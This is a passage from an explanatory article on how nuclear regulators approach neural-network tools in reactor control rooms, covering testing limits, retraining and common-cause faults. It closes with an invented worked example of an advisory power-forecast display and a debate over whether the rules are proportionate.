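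A network in the protection system would have to be extremely reliable. CNSC, ONR and NRC write that nobody can yet calculate how likely an AI component is to fail, and that using one would be very hard to justify where the consequences of failure are severe. Adelard does consider a network that can shut a reactor down, as long as a conventional system or an operator backs it up. The network can then trigger a shutdown but cannot prevent one, so its worst routine failure is an unnecessary shutdown.

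### What the regulators have published so far

The 2024 joint paper contains the most directly relevant example, an AI system that helps control room operators make decisions. No specific standard covers it. The regulators would expect the plant to pick the most suitable existing standards on control rooms, software and classification, identify where they do not fit, and deal with the remaining risk. The plant could do the last of these with AI techniques or with conventional equipment that the standards do cover. The paper is explicitly neither a requirement nor guidance, and approval by one regulator would not bind the others.

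In 2023 the NRC began checking its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides for gaps, and it published the results in October 2024. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports potential gaps in 71 of the guides. The gaps fall into eight categories, including periodic testing, software for critical applications, and a miscellaneous category for training and human factors. A model that forecasts reactor power would need nearly all of the new guidance the contractor recommended, which covers data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and testing and documenting computations and predictions.

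The working group preferred to write guidance, ranging from desk guides for staff to a single guide for all AI. It ranked new regulations among the least desirable options, along with changing nothing and relying on professional societies' AI standards, which do not readily address the gaps. In December 2026, the NRC still described its framework as "generally sufficient" but said clarification might help in some areas.

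(Since an executive order of September 2026, the agency has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, as NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* explains. The new term refers to the same technologies, so even a small feedforward network may now appear under that heading.)

The NRC's most practical work concerns condition monitoring, in which software checks equipment for signs of wear or failure. In *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*, Vilim, Munson and Dennis (2025) describe a rehearsal in which Argonne National Laboratory prepared a mock application for a machine-learning system and Sandia National Laboratories developed a way to evaluate it. Their report was still a draft in March 2026, according to the agenda in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

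In May 2026, NRC (2026) presented a graded approach to condition monitoring based on four factors:

- how much the monitored equipment matters to risk,
- whether the software describes, diagnoses or predicts,
- what its failure could lead to, and
- how proven the technology is.

This approach does not cover operator displays, but its factors are easy to apply to them. A neural network that forecasts power uses fairly new technology, and its failure could lead a crew to take the wrong action, so it would probably attract more scrutiny than a new trend chart, even if both were unclassified.

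Adelard's route map for AI in the UK nuclear industry has three phases, and Adelard judges that the industry is still early in the first. The second phase, one to five years out, would bring the first accepted systems, for low-consequence tasks. AI-based systems in control rooms appear in the third phase, three to ten years out. It is unclear whether advisory tools must wait until then, because the route map also lists software that draws operators' attention to particular alarms as an example with minimal safety risk. ONR's own trials have dealt with other uses. ONR (2026) reports on a seven-month project on computer vision and data classification, in which regulators and companies examined how to provide assurance for new technology.

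The fullest international guide is the IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025. It offers experts' advice and does not represent a consensus of the IAEA's member states. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's (NEA) RegLab exercise, regulators, operators and developers worked through a hypothetical AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. The NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* notes that France's regulator, ASNR, supports the project. ASNR's support is relevant because French crews have the most obvious use for a load-change forecast, and ASNR was not one of the three bodies that wrote the 2024 paper.

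### Where the software rules fit a trained network badly

Under standards for safety software, engineers are expected to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. If the software must shut the reactor down above a certain power, a reviewer can find the line that makes the comparison and the test that exercises it. Nobody can trace a requirement to predict power within 2 points to specific parts of a neural network. The toy network from the start has 11 adjustable numbers, and none of them represents the worth of rod A. Engineers can trace requirements to data instead. If the forecast has to work near the end of a fuel cycle, they can point to the end-of-cycle records in the training set and the test results for that period. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't show why the network gives a particular answer.

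Testing a neural network completely is impractical. A conventional shutdown rule treats every reading below its threshold alike, so a few tests on either side of the threshold reveal a lot about the rest. A network's inputs don't fall into groups that it treats alike, so complete testing would have to cover every combination. Ten inputs with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations, and testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years. CNSC, ONR and NRC conclude that for most AI systems, testing alone cannot give any significant assurance of safety.

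A calculation can sometimes replace testing. Each hidden unit of the toy network produces a number between 0 and 1, and the output is 0.8 times the first, minus 0.4 times the second, plus 0.35. The prediction must therefore lie between −5 and 115 percent of full power for every input. This range is too wide to help an operator. Engineers can narrow it by restricting the inputs, but the calculation becomes much harder for large networks.

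A feedforward network with fixed weights is deterministic. It does the same arithmetic every time, so it gives the same answer to the same input and takes a predictable time. Monte Carlo dropout is an exception because it adds randomness on purpose. Some processors also add numbers in a varying order, which can change the last digits. The IAEA distinguishes this repeatability in use from repeatability in training, where random starting weights can produce a different network each time. Recording the starting weights and the order of the training data largely solves the training problem. A repeatable network can still give surprising answers between the tested points, where nothing guarantees sensible behaviour.

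Retraining is hard to fit into the way plants control changes. A correction to conventional software changes a few lines of code, and engineers can concentrate on the functions those lines affect. Retraining usually changes every weight, so it can introduce errors in cases the old network got right. If an old network gets 17 of 542 test cases wrong and its replacement gets 12 wrong, 5 of those 12 may be new errors, perhaps in a manoeuvre the crew performs every week. Each retrained version is therefore a new design that needs its own review, and a network that retrained itself overnight would be in use the next morning without having been reviewed.

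Copies of a network also share its faults. If two independent protection channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, both fail together about once in a million. Two copies of one network with the same readings fail together once in 1,000, so the second copy gives no protection against errors in the model. IEEE 603 requires that no single failure prevent a protective action, but a shared training error could defeat every channel at once. If 20 reactors use one forecast model, a weakness in its predictions late in the fuel cycle affects all 20. The NRC is revisiting the wider problem of shared faults in conventional digital equipment, and in March it released drafts of *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2026).

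### Testing the crew and the control room together

A forecast can be accurate and still make a control room worse, for example by drawing attention away from an alarm. Integrated system validation looks for such problems by having crews use the finished control room in realistic scenarios. NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for reviewing human factors engineering, covers the method, which works broadly as follows:

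1. The plant chooses scenarios that cover normal operation, equipment failures and accidents, including awkward combinations.
2. It sets up a full-scale simulator with the final displays, alarms and procedures.
3. It recruits crews who resemble the real users and did not help to design the system.
4. Before the trials, it decides what counts as passing, such as keeping the reactor within its limits and completing certain actions in time. It also measures workload and how well the crew understands the plant's condition.
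5. It records every problem, corrects the serious ones and tests the corrections.

In one test scenario for a power forecast, a crew might raise power from 70 to 80 percent while a steam flow sensor drifts and the forecast reads 4 points too low. Halfway through, the grid operator calls with a new request and an unrelated pump alarm sounds. The crew passes if it stops the increase before power reaches 82 percent. In another scenario, the forecast disappears partway through the manoeuvre and the crew has to finish without it.

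The IAEA recommends finding out before deployment whether and how people use an AI system when other sources of information are available. This is a good reason to run trials with crews even when the model has passed every accuracy test. But a validation trial only tests whether the whole control room works acceptably, so a crew could ignore the forecast throughout and still pass. To learn whether the forecast helps, the plant also needs crews who do the same manoeuvres without it.

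NUREG-0711 is guidance for reviewers, not a regulation, and reviewers apply it in proportion to the risk. A new control room would go through the whole programme, while a plant that adds one advisory panel to an existing control room can usually argue for a smaller trial.

### One display from proposal to withdrawal

This example considers a proposed display that would show operators of a pressurized water reactor a ten-minute forecast of total power during planned load changes. The plant and all the results below are invented. The table separates what existing rules generally require for an unclassified display from what regulators or the IAEA only advise. No regulator has endorsed the proposals in the last column.

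| Step | Required | Advised | Proposed here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose and limits | Assessment of the change and its safety importance | Description of what the AI and the crew each do | Ban on using the forecast to run closer to a limit |
| Data records | Records that support the assessment | Version history, no overlap between data sets | Separation by whole manoeuvre and by date |
| Tests | Nothing specific to forecasts | Tests on data the model has not seen | Largest error in each of 100 later manoeuvres |
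| Baseline | Nothing specific | The simplest suitable technology | Fitted point kinetics on the same manoeuvres |
| Silent running | Nothing specific | Gradual deployment | Six months, starting after a refuelling |
| Crew trials | Training and procedures for any new equipment the crew uses | Integrated system validation | Deliberately wrong forecasts, a comparison group |
| Monitoring | Correction of known safety problems | Continuous checks for drift | Withdrawal after four misses in 20 manoeuvres |
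| Retraining | New assessment of the change | Careful choice of data, renewed tests | Case-by-case comparison, new test data |
| Withdrawal | Ability to operate safely without the display | A clear way for people to take over | Any operator may switch it off |

In the US, 10 CFR 50.59 determines whether a plant can make a change without asking the NRC for a licence amendment. In the UK, a standard licence condition requires licensees to control modifications and grade them by safety significance. Under both rules, the requirements depend on how the change could affect safety.

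The plant therefore first states in writing that the display covers planned changes between 50 and 100 percent power, but not start-ups, emergencies or the axial power difference. No procedure may direct the crew to act on the forecast alone. The plant defines a failure as an error of more than 3 points without a warning on the screen. It also concludes that the protection system works the same whether the forecast is right, wrong or missing, and connects the display through a one-way link to ensure this.

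The plant uses 300 of its 400 recorded load changes, all from earlier fuel cycles, to train and adjust the network, and sets aside the 100 most recent. Any synthetic examples come only from the training manoeuvres. For each manoeuvre, engineers record the fuel burnup, the boron concentration, the latest rod worths and the date of every sensor calibration. With a calibration log, Wu and Conti would have learned early about the rescaled power sensor at IEA-R1. The IAEA suggests that plants may need to keep raw sensor data indefinitely to explain later failures.

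To check whether the network is worth having, engineers fit a point kinetics model with heat feedback and steam demand to the same 300 manoeuvres, then run both models on the other 100.

| Test manoeuvres | Network | Fitted point kinetics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 from the early and middle part of the cycle | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 from late in the cycle | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| All 100 | 0.94 | 1.16 |

(Average of the largest error in each manoeuvre, in points of full power.)

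The network does better on average over the whole cycle, but the point kinetics model does better late in the cycle. The plant therefore uses the network only in the first part of the cycle and displays the point kinetics forecast after that. If the network had done worse in both parts, the plant should have dropped it. CNSC, ONR and NRC point out that engineering standards call for technology as simple as the job allows, so a network that only matches the seven equations of point kinetics is hard to justify.

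None of the network's errors in the 80 earlier manoeuvres exceeded 3 points, but 80 manoeuvres are too few to rule out a true failure rate of up to 3.7 percent. The engineers also chose the restriction after seeing the results, which makes the remaining results look slightly too good. They can get the new data they need from silent running.

During silent running, the network receives live readings and stores its forecasts where the crew cannot see them. The plant starts just after refuelling, so that the network is tested on a core it was not trained on, and freezes the weights. Over six months, the plant records 90 load changes, and the network fails in two of them. In both, the grid operator changed the request partway through and the network kept using the old turbine schedule. The archived tests had not revealed this problem because they gave the network the turbine load that actually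 occurred. The engineers add a rule that removes the forecast as soon as the plan changes and restores it only after someone enters the new one. They repeat the affected tests before going further.

The crews then try the display on the simulator. Some see only a good trend chart, others see the chart and the forecast, and a few sessions include a wrong forecast. If crews follow a wrong forecast past the limit, improving the model's accuracy will not fix the problem, and the plant has to change the display, change the training, or abandon the forecast.

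Monitoring the network's accuracy is harder once the crew can see its forecasts, because the crew may act on a forecast and change the outcome. If the screen predicts 83 percent power and the crew responds by stopping the rods early, power may settle at 80. A simple comparison records a 3-point error, even though the forecast served its purpose. To avoid this, a program can rerun each forecast afterwards with the rod movements the crew actually made. Engineers then compare the result with the measured power, and withdraw the network if four of the last 20 independent manoeuvres fall outside its 95 percent band.

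A year later, the plant's engineers want to retrain the network on the additional data. The 100 original test manoeuvres are no longer an independent test, since the engineers used them to decide where the network could operate. They set aside 60 newer ones and run the old and new versions side by side. The new version has a lower average error, but its error is more than 1 point higher in six manoeuvres, all of them returns to full power a few hours after a deep reduction. Xenon changes quickly in that period, so the engineers keep the old version until they have found the cause. A version that passes would still run for another 20 manoeuvres without showing operators its predictions, and operators would get a briefing on how its errors differ from the old version's. The old version stays available in case the plant needs to return to it.

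The display turns off automatically after anyone recalibrates or replaces a sensor it uses, and it stays off until someone has checked the effect. Operators can also switch it off without asking permission. Crews make one load change in ten without it, which keeps them in practice and confirms that the plant does not depend on it.

### Are the rules too strict for advice?

Some in the industry could reasonably object that this is a lot of work for a forecast that is only displayed to operators. Operators already use hand calculations and their own judgment, and nobody demands a measured failure rate for either. An independent system protects the reactor whatever the display shows. If the forecast is better than the crew's own estimate, each year of delay also means more poorly planned manoeuvres. Clear guidance is lacking too, and Dennis acknowledges that without it, neither the applicant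 nor the reviewer can easily tell when an application is complete, so a cautious company may do far more than necessary or not apply at all. Adelard's timetable of three to ten years for control rooms would discourage many developers.

ONR has signalled some sympathy with this view. In its plan for 2026/27, ONR promises to be "less risk-averse and more open to innovation".

The binding rules require rather little of an unclassified display. In the worked example, they require an assessment of the change, training and a plant that can run without the forecast, but no test on unseen manoeuvres and no comparison with a simpler model. A plant could therefore comply with a network that had memorized its training data. Calling the forecast "advisory" may also overstate how independent the crew is of it. Operators are a safeguard only if they check the forecast against their instruments, and CNSC,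 ONR and NRC warn that people may stop checking a system that usually works.

The objection is strongest for planning aids, and for displays whose errors show up within minutes while the reactor stays far from its limits, because requiring protection-grade software there would add cost and little safety. It is weakest where a plant wants to use the forecast to run closer to its operating limits. Participants in the RegLab exercise considered AI that would justify doing so, and Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they insisted on diverse and redundant barriers. They discussed using a physics model to corroborate the AI's output as one option.

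Large crew trials are expensive because they take licensed operators off shift. It costs less to test the network on whole manoeuvres left out of its training data, fit a point kinetics model and run the network without showing operators its output, since these need engineers' time and data that the plant already collects. If the plant has done these cheaper tests well, a regulator could reasonably accept a small crew trial for a display used far from any limit, and ask for a large one when the plant wants to rely on the forecast for more.
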